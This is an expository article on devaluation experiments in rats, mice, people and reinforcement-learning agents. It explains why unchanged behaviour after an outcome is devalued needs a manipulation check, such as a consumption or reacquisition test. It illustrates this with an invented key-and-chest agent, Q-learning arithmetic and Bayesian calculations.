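# Manipulation checks and null results in devaluation experiments on artificial agents

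## What is a devaluation experiment, and what would unchanged behaviour show?

A devaluation experiment is a way to find out why an agent performs an action. The agent can be anything that acts and learns, such as a rat, a person or a computer program. The experimenter lets it learn that an action earns an outcome, such as a food pellet or a coin, then makes the outcome worthless and watches whether the agent keeps performing the action. Psychologists established the method with rats around 1980, and later researchers adapted it for people and simulated learners. An agent that stops was evidently working for the outcome, but unchanged behaviour is much harder to interpret because a habit, a new goal or a failure of the experiment can each produce it.

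### Three stages, kept apart

Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, describe a standard version of the experiment. In the training stage, rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. In the devaluation stage, the rats were given a long time to eat one of the foods, which made that food less appealing but not the other. In the devaluation test, the rats could choose between the two actions, but neither delivered anything. They clearly preferred the action that had earned the food they had not been eating.

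Satiety is only one way to lower an outcome's value. Animal researchers often pair the food with a toxin that makes the animal ill. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes a task in which people learned that the chocolates they had been earning were infested with cockroaches. In the simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, the food's value to the learner changed from 1 to −1. For an AI agent, Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose either setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

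In all these versions the agent meets the devalued outcome away from the trained action. If the lever itself began to deliver poisoned food, any learner that drops unrewarded actions would soon stop pressing it, whether or not it had ever pressed to get food. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) reports that even very extensively trained actions adjust rapidly once they deliver the devalued outcome. Devaluing the food away from the lever rules out this explanation for reduced pressing. The rat has never received bad food for pressing the lever, so if it presses less from the start of the test, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad.

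Testing in extinction, meaning without delivering the outcome, protects the same inference because the agent learns nothing new about the outcome during the test. But agents also slow down when nothing arrives, so a low rate of pressing is hard to interpret without a comparison. The experiment in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* gave each mouse 45 minutes of free feeding before each of two tests on separate days, once with the flavour it had earned by pressing the lever and once with another flavour. The mice ate similar amounts both times, so fullness alone could not explain a difference in pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had worked for. If they had pressed equally in both tests, that would have been a null result, called insensitivity.

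### Goals, habits and ends in themselves

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what it leads to and the agent wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is an action that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Long training on a single action for a single outcome favours habits, especially when rewards become available only after a time interval. But Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that even these conditions do not reliably make behaviour insensitive to the outcome's value.

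Sensitivity to devaluation is positive evidence of goal-directed control. Turner and Balleine (2023) note in *Stimulus control of habits* that no comparable criterion has become established for habits, so researchers often infer a habit from the absence of a difference. Balleine and Dezfouli object that this amounts to asserting the null hypothesis. An actor with a faulty goal-directed system, who is confused or forgetful or has trouble connecting beliefs about outcomes with desires for them, would give the same result even without a habit.

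An intrinsic goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas a mere means matters only for what it makes possible. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, expresses this distinction through the reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for its desirability. An end has a nonzero number, and a mere means has zero.

Rigoli cites an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats first learned that a visual cue announced sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with illness, and afterwards gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats still pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself, not just as a means to sugar water. That is a reasonable reading, but it depends on the sugar water having lost its appeal, since a rat that still wanted it would also have had a reason to work for the cue.

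### An invented example: keys and chests

Suppose a program learns by reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. It moves through mazes that contain keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and pays 1 point. Picking up a key pays nothing. Every step costs a tiny fraction of a point, so that an agent with nothing to gain does best by standing still. (Without that cost, a perfectly goal-directed agent would have no reason to stop.)

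After training, the experimenter puts the program in rooms with unlocked chests and no keys, where opening a chest no longer gives a reward. A second copy of the program visits the same rooms but still gets a reward for opening chests. The experimenter then switches off learning, returns both copies to the mazes, and ends each episode before either can open a chest. The two copies collect the same number of keys.

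One explanation for unchanged behaviour is habit. Seeing a key triggers the movements that pick it up, as it did throughout training, regardless of what chests are worth. Another is that keys have become an intrinsic goal, which the program pursues for their own sake. Either would be an interesting discovery about what the training produced.

The mundane explanation is that the program never registered that chests are worthless. It collects keys to open chests, as a goal-directed agent should if chests still have value for it. This would be a failed manipulation, meaning that the experimenter carried out the devaluation procedure but it did not lower the outcome's value for the agent.

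Real agents have behaved in ways similar to the example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. But the test changed the supply of keys and left the value of the chests the same, so we can't infer from it what the agent would have done with worthless chests.

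*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a similar environment and defines two candidate goals. Under the true goal, keys are useful only for opening chests, while the proxy goal also rewards collecting keys. Mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly separate the two, since both goals favour picking up keys and opening chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent following the proxy goal makes long detours for surplus keys. This kind of test can reveal an excessive interest in keys, but a habit of picking them up could produce many of the same detours.

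### What must hold before behaviour can change

For the program to stop collecting keys because chests are worthless, four things must all be true:

1. The outcome has lost its worth for the agent.
2. That loss is available to the agent in the test situation.
3. The agent knows which action leads to the outcome.
4. This knowledge controls the action.

The core of this list comes from Griffiths and colleagues, who treat goal-directed action as the integration of causal knowledge with the value of the outcome. They note that either can be deficient, or the integration can fail.

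Rigoli describes an experiment by Balleine in which the outcome kept its value. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Some then ate until they were full, yet in extinction they pressed as often as the rats that were still hungry. These rats had only ever eaten the food while hungry and had not learned that it is worth less on a full stomach, so their unchanged pressing did not show a habit. Once presses delivered food again, the full rats stopped within a few trials. People can also have reasons to keep working for a supposedly devalued outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that participants who have just eaten their fill of a snack may keep earning it to eat later.

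Even when an outcome really loses its worth to an agent, the loss may not last until the test. The clearest case is a language model, a program trained to predict text, when the only information it has about the devaluation is a message in its current conversation. Schulz and Scheuber explain that a new conversation removes whatever the old one contained. If an experimenter announced the devaluation in one conversation and tested the model in another, the model would have no information about the devaluation during the test.

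An agent that doesn't know what an action earns is a more awkward case, because it may still perform the action perfectly well. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a study by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did, but knew less about which outcome each response earned. After hearing that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients more often kept responding for them. Gillan and colleagues interpreted this as weak goal-directed control and too much reliance on habit, but the patients' gap in knowledge might explain much of the result without any unusually strong habit. The task in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* guards against this problem by requiring six consecutive correct answers about which action earns which outcome before the devaluation begins.

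Both interesting explanations of the key-collecting program concern what controls the action. If collecting is a habit, the sight of a key triggers it, even though the program may have all the relevant information. The program may also have the information that keys lead only to worthless chests and collect them anyway because having keys has become an intrinsic goal. So even a flawless devaluation would not rule out either explanation.

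A null result shows that some link is broken but not which one, as lesion studies in rats illustrate. Griffiths and colleagues report that rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, fail to reduce an action after its outcome loses value. These rats still respond normally when an action stops making any difference to whether food arrives, so they seem to know what their actions do but have trouble using the outcome's new value to guide them. According to Dolan and Dayan, damage to the prelimbic cortex abolishes sensitivity to both changes. A devaluation test on its own would show the same insensitivity in both groups.

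A devaluation experiment therefore needs a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the devaluation took effect. For instance, a consumption test offers the agent the outcome freely, and a reacquisition test lets the agent earn it again by performing the action.

### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning theory renders the contrast between habits and goal-directed actions as a difference in where an action's value comes from. A model-free agent stores a value for each action in each situation and looks it up when it has to choose. A model-based agent has a model of the world, meaning a record of what leads to what and what each result is worth, and computes the value from that record at the time of choice. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the usual rule for updating a stored value, known as Q-learning:

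Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is the highest stored value among the actions available in s′. The learning rate η sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

If γ = 0.9 and a chest comes directly after a key, then, ignoring the small penalty for each step, training gives opening a chest a stored value of 1 and picking up a key a stored value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the devaluation stage the program opens chests and receives nothing, so the stored value of opening them falls to 0. The rule corrects only the value of the action just taken, and no keys were present, so the stored value of picking one up stays at 0.9. A model-based agent that has registered the change computes 0.9 × 0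 = 0 and leaves the keys alone.

The same arithmetic shows why the experimenter has to switch learning off. If learning stays on, the first key the model-free program picks up leads to a chest with a stored value of 0, so with η = 0.1 the value of picking up a key drops from 0.9 to 0.81. After enough keys the program would stop collecting them, even though it had opened no chests during the test.

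Now give the program a model again, and vary what it has registered and what it values:

| Agent | Worth of a chest to the agent | Worth of a key in itself | Value of picking up a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, devaluation registered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-based, devaluation not registered | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Model-free, old value still stored | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Model-based, keys an intrinsic goal | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

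The last three agents would all collect keys at the same rate. The numbers are chosen to produce this match, but the same match could occur in real agents.

An agent can also be sensitive to devaluation without planning with a full model. Carvalho and colleagues describe an intermediate design, the successor representation, which stores how often each situation leads to each later one and combines these predictions with current rewards. Such an agent would stop collecting keys once it registered that chests no longer give any reward, but it would carry on for a while if chests kept their value and the route from keys to chests changed. Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change. People learned two sequences, one ending in $10 and the other in $1, and then either the payments or the routes were swapped. They adapted to both changes, but significantly better to swapped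 payments, which suggests a mixture of planning and stored predictions.

Equating habits with model-free learning is also open to dispute. Model-free learning stores values based on past reward, whereas some newer accounts, summarised in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, attribute habits to repetition alone. In the two experiments of *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, people who showed more model-based learning during training were later more sensitive to devaluation, but the signature of model-free learning had no separate relationship with that sensitivity.

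## How do animal researchers check that a devaluation took effect?

Animal researchers check a devaluation mainly with consumption tests and reacquisition tests. How they devalued the food partly determines when they run these checks and how much the results can show.

### Devaluing food with illness or satiety

Rats avoid a food if they became ill after eating it. To devalue a food in this way, an experimenter lets the rat eat some and then injects lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. Steinfeld (2019), in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, did this with rats that had learned to press a lever for grain pellets. In sessions without the lever, the rats could at first eat up to 50 pellets before the injection. By the end of twelve days and six injections, they ate less than one pellet on average.

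Control rats need similar experience of the food and the illness, but without a chance to connect them. Steinfeld gave control rats the pellets and the injections on different days. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) injected control rats six hours after they drank sucrose. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, Nelson and Killcross (2013) injected control rats with harmless salt water instead. With that simpler control, a fall in the devalued rats' pressing could reflect a general after-effect of nausea. This is less of a worry for a null result, because such an after-effect should make the devalued rats press less.

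Satiety can devalue a food without making the animal ill. Mukherjee, Rougeux and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, gave mice free access for an hour to either the pellets they had been earning or their standard chow, then immediately ran a 15-minute devaluation test. After a day of retraining, the researchers repeated the procedure with the other food so they could compare each mouse with itself.

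Researchers can use satiety repeatedly on the same animals, as Mukherjee and colleagues did at three stages of training. But appetite soon returns, so the test and any check have to follow quickly. An aversion caused by illness lasts much longer, so Nelson and Killcross could run an extinction test, a reacquisition test and a consumption test on three successive days.

### Offering the food and letting the animal earn it

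Steinfeld gave the devalued and control rats a consumption test on the day after the devaluation test. Each rat received ten pellets, about one every 30 seconds, with no lever available, and Steinfeld counted how many it ate. If devalued rats refuse pellets that control rats eat, the pellets have lost their value for the devalued rats. Steinfeld used the same chambers as in the devaluation test, so the result also showed that the pellets had lost their value there. A consumption test in the home cage can't show this, since an aversion may be tied to one place.

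Even a simple count of pellets eaten can be wrong. Two devalued rats in Steinfeld's first experiment appeared to eat four and five pellets in one chamber but none in the other. Steinfeld suspected a faulty dispenser, because an undelivered pellet looks the same in the records as an eaten one.

Steinfeld ran the reacquisition test a day later, returning the lever and letting the rats earn pellets for 30 minutes on the same schedule as in training. The pellets kept the control rats pressing, but the devalued rats pressed far less.

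A reacquisition test, in which lever presses earn the devalued food, shows two things that a consumption test does not. It shows whether a rat that refuses the food from a dish also applies its aversion to food it earns with the lever, which it might not. It also shows whether the lever press can be reduced at all. If a drug made a rat press constantly, whatever the consequences, the rat would appear insensitive in the devaluation test but might still refuse the food in a consumption test. Only the reacquisition test would show that even direct experience of the food could not reduce its pressing.

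Balleine and colleagues used this reasoning in an experiment with thirsty rats. To get sucrose, the rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single pairing of sucrose with illness, they performed the second action less in extinction, but not the first. The researchers considered whether the devaluation had simply affected the first action less. If so, that action should also have declined less once the two actions earned sucrose again. Instead, both actions began at about the same rate as in the control rats and then quickly declined to a similar degree. In a second experiment, the first action also fell in extinction, but only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again since their illness.

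A fall in responding during the reacquisition test is not evidence that the action was goal-directed all along, because habitual responding also weakens once it produces the devalued food.

Some researchers also record a third measure, visits to the recess where the food arrives. In the first of Nelson and Killcross's experiments, rats whose food had been devalued visited it during the extinction test at 39% of their earlier rate, compared with 109% for control rats. The drop was no smaller among the rats whose lever pressing had not changed. An advantage of this measure is that researchers record it during the same minutes as the null result, before the rats are given the food again. But an animal may approach a place where food usually appears without using any knowledge of what its actions produce. Fewer visits therefore support the claim that the food has lost its appeal, but they don't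 show that the rat connected this with the lever.

### The experiments of Adams and Dickinson

Both checks were important in one of the earliest devaluation experiments, which Christopher Adams (1980) reported in *Post-conditioning devaluation of an instrumental reinforcer has no effect on extinction performance*. Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose, then devalued the sucrose for some of them. In extinction, these rats pressed as much as the others.

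On its own, that result could have meant that the devaluation had failed. But the devalued rats ate much less sucrose when Adams offered it to them, so it had clearly lost much of its appeal. They also pressed much less when pressing earned sucrose again, so the aversion was active in the chamber with the lever and could reduce pressing. A failed devaluation was no longer a plausible explanation, and the result showed that the rats' pressing in extinction did not depend on what sucrose was now worth to them. The checks could not show whether this was because of a habit or because the rats had never learned what pressing earned.

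A year later, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found the opposite. In two experiments, hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. In extinction, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less.

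Both groups of rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment had learned to avoid a familiar food, so general distress or a loss of interest in food could not easily explain why only one group pressed less. A stronger aversion to the earned food could still have explained it, because it might have disturbed the rats' behaviour more generally. Reacquisition tests confirmed that the two aversions were of comparable strength. Adams and Dickinson thus used a manipulation check to support a positive result. They concluded that their design was relevant to the dispute at the time over whether animals learn what their actions earn.

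Adams proposed a way to reconcile such results in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982). According to Steinfeld's summary, rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses did not. This is the classic evidence that long training turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

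The comparison also shows why both groups need a check. Rats that have earned 500 pellets have eaten five times as many without becoming ill as rats that have earned 100, and it is harder to make an animal avoid a familiar food. If the devaluation worked less well after long training, these rats would keep pressing even if they were still goal-directed.

Steinfeld's second experiment used both checks after long training. Sixteen rats each earned 360 pellets, and half the rats then acquired an aversion to the pellets. When Steinfeld tested them in the training chamber, the devalued and control rats pressed at similar rates. But the devalued rats refused most of the pellets in the consumption test, and they pressed far less than the control rats over the reacquisition session.

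Steinfeld also analyzed the first minute of reacquisition separately, when the rats had barely encountered the pellets again, and found no reliable difference between the groups. But in an earlier experiment with only 90 earned pellets, the devalued rats pressed less from the first minute. This fits the idea that a habit weakens only after it starts to produce the devalued food. Still, one minute of pressing from two groups of eight rats is a small amount of data. In Steinfeld's third experiment, some rats pressed less in extinction, as goal-directed rats should, but they showed no reliable difference in the first minute of reacquisition either.

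Before the main test of the second experiment, Steinfeld gave the rats several sessions without food in a different chamber. In the first session, the devalued rats did press less. They evidently knew that pressing earned pellets and that pellets were now bad, but this knowledge made no visible difference when they returned to the training chamber. Steinfeld suggests that the change of surroundings weakened the habit and let the outcome's value affect pressing. But the difference disappeared by the second session in the different chamber, which Steinfeld finds hard to explain.

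### Rats that kept working for a food they avoided

Usually the devalued animals press less in reacquisition. Nelson and Killcross found an exception while studying how dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, affects habit formation. They first gave rats daily injections of amphetamine for a week. Their earlier work had shown that this makes pressing insensitive to devaluation after training so brief that pressing would normally still be goal-directed.

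After a week without injections, the rats learned to press a lever for a sweetened, flavoured drink. Before the training sessions, half of them received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and the other half received salt water. Nelson and Killcross had each rat earn 120 portions over the three main sessions so that all the rats had the same exposure to the drink. They then paired the drink with illness for half of each group. The rats were drug-free in all later tests.

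In extinction, the devaluation made no difference to pressing in either group. In reacquisition, the devalued rats in the salt-water group pressed less than their controls. The devalued rats in the eticlopride group kept pressing at about the same rate as their controls, even though their presses now delivered the drink that had come before their illness.

Nelson and Killcross recognised that the aversion might simply have failed to form. The next day they moved the rats to feeding cages and gave them 15 minutes of free access to the drink:

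| Injection before training | Effect of devaluation on pressing in extinction | Effect of devaluation on pressing in reacquisition | Drink consumed by devalued rats | Drink consumed by control rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water | None | Reduced | 3.3 ml | 6.2 ml |
| Eticlopride | None | None | 4.2 ml | 7.0 ml |

Devalued rats drank 47% less than their controls in the salt-water group and 41% less in the eticlopride group, and these effects did not differ reliably. The devalued eticlopride rats also made fewer visits to the place where the drink arrived, both in extinction and in reacquisition. These rats had acquired an aversion and could hold back at least one response because of it.

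An ordinary habit weakens in reacquisition, as it did in the salt-water group, but the eticlopride rats kept pressing. Nelson and Killcross describe these rats' behaviour as compulsive, meaning it continues despite adverse consequences. If the researchers had used only the reacquisition test, they might have concluded that the devaluation had failed in these rats. The consumption test let them distinguish an animal that still wants the drink from one that avoids it when it is free but keeps working for it.

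This interpretation has some weak points. There were only eight rats in each condition, and the aversion was partial. The rats still drank some of the devalued drink, so perhaps it was worth a few presses to them. But the devalued rats in the salt-water group also kept drinking some of it, and they did cut back their pressing. The aversion may also have been stronger originally than when it was measured, since the rats could earn the drink the day before the measurement without becoming ill. Nelson and Killcross could not entirely exclude a general tendency to repeat responses, although the drop in visits to the food recess makes this less likely.

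It is also unclear whether the effect requires both drugs. In a separate experiment, rats that had received eticlopride but no amphetamine pressed less in reacquisition after devaluation, as other rats did. But their eticlopride dose was less than half that of the rats given both drugs, so the absence of amphetamine was not the only difference.

### What recent rodent studies measure

Current studies differ widely in how they check for satiety. Mukherjee and colleagues returned their mice to the feeding cages right after each devaluation test and offered them 2 grams of pellets and 2 grams of chow for 15 minutes. A mouse that is tired only of pellets should prefer chow. If it avoids both foods, it may just be full.

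*Dorsomedial Striatum (DMS) CB1R Signaling Promotes Pavlovian Devaluation Sensitivity* describes a similar 30-minute choice after each test of how rats responded to a cue for food. The researchers infused a drug into the brain between the feeding and the test, then waited ten minutes. This gave the rats' appetite more time than usual to recover, so a later check was especially useful. Satiety fades with time, so an animal that still avoids the food after the test was probably also avoiding it during the test. A failed check is harder to interpret, because the satiety may have worn off only after the test ended.

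Other studies measure how much the animals eat during the feeding period before the test. This is weaker evidence because it measures how much of the treatment the animals received, not its effect. A mouse that eats a lot in an hour may have had enough of the food, or it may like the food enough to want more. Researchers also can't tell from the amount eaten whether the mouse has lost interest in that food or in food generally.

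The same measurement is more informative when researchers use illness to devalue the food. How much the animal eats at each meal after the first injection shows how much of an aversion it has already formed, as when the meals of Steinfeld's rats shrank. But this shows the aversion only in the place where the animal ate, so the experimenters in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex* gave the last pairing of food and illness in the test chamber.

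A consumption test after the devaluation test can be hard to interpret when it offers only one food. In *Corticosterone accelerates behavioral inflexibility via plasticity-related gene expression in the dorsal striatum*, mice had 90 minutes with sugar pellets, then a 10-minute lever test, then another 90 minutes with the pellets. Weighing the pellets before and after each feeding period shows whether the mice ate less the second time. But a drop could reflect general fullness, which a choice between two foods would help to rule out.

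It also matters which animals receive the check. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* included a choice test between its two flavours only for a separate group of eight mice. Those mice drank more of the flavour they had not just been given, which shows that they could tell the flavours apart and that satiety could be specific to one. However, they had fed for 90 minutes, while the mice in the main experiment had fed for only 45.

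The mice with limited training were sensitive to devaluation, which suggests that 45 minutes of feeding was enough to reduce the flavour's appeal. The mice with extended training pressed at similar rates in both tests, probably out of habit, but they had also consumed more of that flavour during training. A choice test in the same mice would have shown whether the feeding had reduced its appeal for them too.

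In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017), rats had to wait for a lever to appear, then press it five times to earn either pellets or sucrose. After being fed to satiety, rats trained with pellets pressed less, but rats trained with sucrose did not. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no consumption test after these sessions. They point out that other rats, which worked for sucrose with the lever always present, pressed less after the same kind of feeding. This shows that the procedure can devalue sucrose, but not that it did so in the rats that kept pressing.

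The amounts eaten beforehand still revealed a possible bias in this study. Rats took in more calories from pellets than from sucrose. Pellets were the comparison food for rats trained with sucrose, so general fullness could have lowered pressing in the comparison condition and hidden an effect of devaluation. Vandaele and colleagues repeated the experiment using a comparison drink with the same calories as sucrose, and the rats remained insensitive to devaluation.

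They then devalued the foods with illness and ran a stronger check. Before the devaluation test, they placed the food in the recess of the test chamber for five minutes and measured how much the rats consumed. Rats with an aversion consumed much less than control rats but pressed just as much in extinction. Even the rats trained with pellets did so, although they had pressed less after being fed to satiety. Vandaele and colleagues suspect that eating pellets had made these rats less hungry in general. If so, their reduced pressing was not evidence of sensitivity to devaluation, and a choice between two foods after the test could have helped to detect the problem.

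Researchers can also combine the two standard checks by measuring, in a single session, whether animals will work for the devalued food and whether they will eat it. After devaluing sucrose pellets with illness and testing in extinction, Turner and Balleine let their rats earn the pellets again to confirm that the devalued group would respond less. They also counted the earned pellets that the rats left uneaten.

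Other studies report no check at all. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (Jackson, Houston and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary mice with BTBR mice, a strain that researchers use to study autism. Before the devaluation test, the mice had an hour of free access to either the pellets they had earned or their usual food. The BTBR mice pressed significantly less after eating the pellets (p = 0.032), but the 20 ordinary mice did not (p = 0.17). Jackson and colleagues concluded that the ordinary mice had formed a habit and that the BTBR mice had remained goal-directed.

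The paper does not report how much the mice ate during that hour or any consumption test afterwards. The ordinary mice may have formed a habit, but they may also have eaten fewer pellets or tired of them less. In a second test, each press delayed the next pellet, and the BTBR mice reduced their pressing more readily. This result gives some independent support for a difference between the strains. But the second test changed the effect of pressing, not the value of the pellets, so it cannot show that the hour of feeding had devalued them.

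## Why can insensitivity not be read without a check?

A program that keeps collecting keys after chests are devalued may be insensitive to what chests are worth, or it may still value chests because the devaluation failed. An observer who sees only the key collecting can't tell which.

If the observer knew that the devaluation had worked, the key collecting would be strong evidence of insensitivity, because a goal-directed program would have stopped. If the devaluation were known to have failed, the key collecting would favour neither account. The observer usually does not know whether it worked, so how strongly the null result supports insensitivity depends on how likely the devaluation was to work.

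The same ambiguity arises outside devaluation research. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral dilemmas, covers studies that tried to change how people think while they judge. If the judgements stay the same, how people think may not influence them, or the manipulation may have failed to change how people think.

### A calculation with invented numbers

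Suppose an experimenter tests 20,000 programs, of which 30% are insensitive to the value of chests and 70% are goal-directed. The devaluation works in 70% of the programs of each kind. A program keeps collecting keys with probability 0.95 if it is insensitive or if its devaluation failed. If it is goal-directed and its devaluation worked, the probability is 0.05.

Of the 6,000 insensitive programs, 5,700 keep collecting. Among the 14,000 goal-directed programs, the devaluation works in 9,800, and 490 of those keep collecting. It fails in the other 4,200, and 3,990 of those keep collecting. In total, 10,180 programs keep collecting, and 5,700 of them (56%) are insensitive.

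Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single program. A goal-directed program persists with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32, so:

P(insensitive | persists) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.32) ≈ 0.56

Persistence raises the probability of insensitivity from 0.3 to 0.56, so a program that persists is only slightly more likely than not to be insensitive. This is mainly because of failed devaluations, which account for 3,990 of the 4,480 goal-directed programs that persist.

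Now add a manipulation check that passes 90% of working devaluations and 10% of failed ones:

| Programs that keep collecting keys | All | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive | 5,700 | 3,762 | 1,938 |
| Goal-directed, devaluation worked | 490 | 441 | 49 |
| Goal-directed, devaluation failed | 3,990 | 399 | 3,591 |
| Probability of insensitivity | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

If the program passes the check, the probability that it is not goal-directed rises to 0.82. If it fails, the probability falls to 0.35, close to the 0.3 it had before the experiment. A failed check therefore mostly cancels the evidence from the devaluation test, and is not evidence that the program is goal-directed. With a perfect check, a pass would raise the probability to 0.89 and a fail would return it to exactly 0.3.

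If the devaluation never works, both kinds of program persist with probability 0.95, so unchanged behaviour does not help the experimenter tell them apart, and the probability of insensitivity stays at 0.3.

### What the calculation assumes

The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 0.3. If only 10% of programs were insensitive, persistence would raise the probability of insensitivity to 0.25, and persistence with a passed check would raise it to 0.54. The strength of the evidence is the same for both starting figures. Persistence alone is about three times as likely from an insensitive program as from a goal-directed one, and persistence with a passed check is about ten times as likely.

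The example also assumes that the devaluation works equally often in both kinds of agent. Insensitive agents persist whether or not the devaluation works, so only the success rate among goal-directed agents affects how to interpret an unchecked null result. If that rate were 40% instead of 70%, persistence would raise the probability of insensitivity only to 0.41, even if the devaluation worked in every insensitive agent. An experimenter who knows only the overall success rate could miss this.

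The calculation also assumes that the check's errors are independent of the devaluation test. Suppose some programs learn that chests are worthless in the room where the check takes place, but do not carry this over to the maze. They would pass the check and keep collecting keys even though they are goal-directed. If the check passed half of all failed devaluations for reasons like this, a pass would raise the probability from 0.56 to 0.65. If it passed 90% of them, the probability would stay at 0.56. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* therefore recommends that researchers choose a check known to be highly reliable, and also measure other things that the manipulation might have changed.

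A manipulation check cannot make up for a poor devaluation test. If goal-directed programs persisted 30% of the time even when the devaluation had worked, perhaps because the test was short and noisy, the probability that a persisting program is not goal-directed would be only 0.55 after a passed check.

Finally, a subject can be insensitive without acting from habit. It may be confused or not know what its actions earn. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that it may also be apathetic, or may start exploring once it notices that nothing arrives. If two thirds of the insensitive programs in the example were habitual, the probability of a habit after a passed check would be about 0.55.

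### No effect, or an effect too small to detect

A null result can mean that the agents did not respond to the devaluation, or that they did and the study was too small to show it. An ordinary significance test doesn't distinguish these, because either is likely to produce a p-value above 0.05.

Small studies are common in this field, and Watson and colleagues warn that many animal experiments have too little statistical power to support conclusions from a null result. They add that extinction makes the problem worse, because responding falls during the session and the gap between valued and devalued actions usually shrinks with it. An analysis of the first few minutes is therefore more likely to find goal-directed behaviour than an analysis of the whole session. A researcher could bias the result in either direction by choosing the time window, so Watson and colleagues favour plotting both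 response rates over time.

An equivalence test can provide positive support for the absence of an effect. The researcher chooses in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large. Suppose the limit is 3 lever presses per minute. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference between devalued and control rats runs from −1 to 2, the researcher can conclude that the groups pressed at practically the same rate. If it runs from −6 to 5, the result is inconclusive, although the difference would be statistically non-significant in both cases.

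A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under a specified alternative. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used one to compare people who had trained for one day with people who had trained for three. The effect of devaluation did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.166), but the Bayes factor favoured the model without a difference by only 1.62 to 1, which is hardly any evidence for that model.

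Neither method corrects for a failed manipulation. Both can show that behaviour did not change, but a failed devaluation also leaves behaviour unchanged, and a larger sample only makes the researcher surer that it didn't change. Suppose the experimenter tests many copies of one program, and the devaluation either works in all of them or fails in all of them. If it fails 30% of the time, all the copies of a goal-directed program will persist 30% of the time. With a prior probability of insensitivity of 0.3, the probability after testing can't rise above 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.59, however many copies persist, compared with 0.56 after testing a single program.

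If a devaluation procedure is flawed, it will probably fail in every copy of a program, so testing more copies is unlikely to help. More agents would help if the devaluation succeeded or failed independently in each, because some goal-directed agents would then stop pursuing the devalued outcome.

A hypothesis that changing x will change y predicts nothing about y in an experiment that never changed x, as Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager argue in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?* (2021). They regard statistics as subordinate to research design because even the most elaborate analysis is meaningless if the manipulation was ineffective.

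### Devaluations that work in only some agents

When a devaluation works in some agents and fails in others, the average effect shrinks in proportion:

average effect = effect where the devaluation works × share of agents in which it works

If an aversion makes goal-directed rats press 10 fewer times per minute, but only 40% of the rats acquire it, the group's average falls by 4 presses per minute. Researchers can easily miss an effect that has shrunk this much. With 17 rats in each group, an effect of one standard deviation has about an 80% chance of reaching significance. If the effect shrinks to 0.4 standard deviations, the chance drops to about 20%, and researchers would need around 100 rats per group to restore it to 80%.

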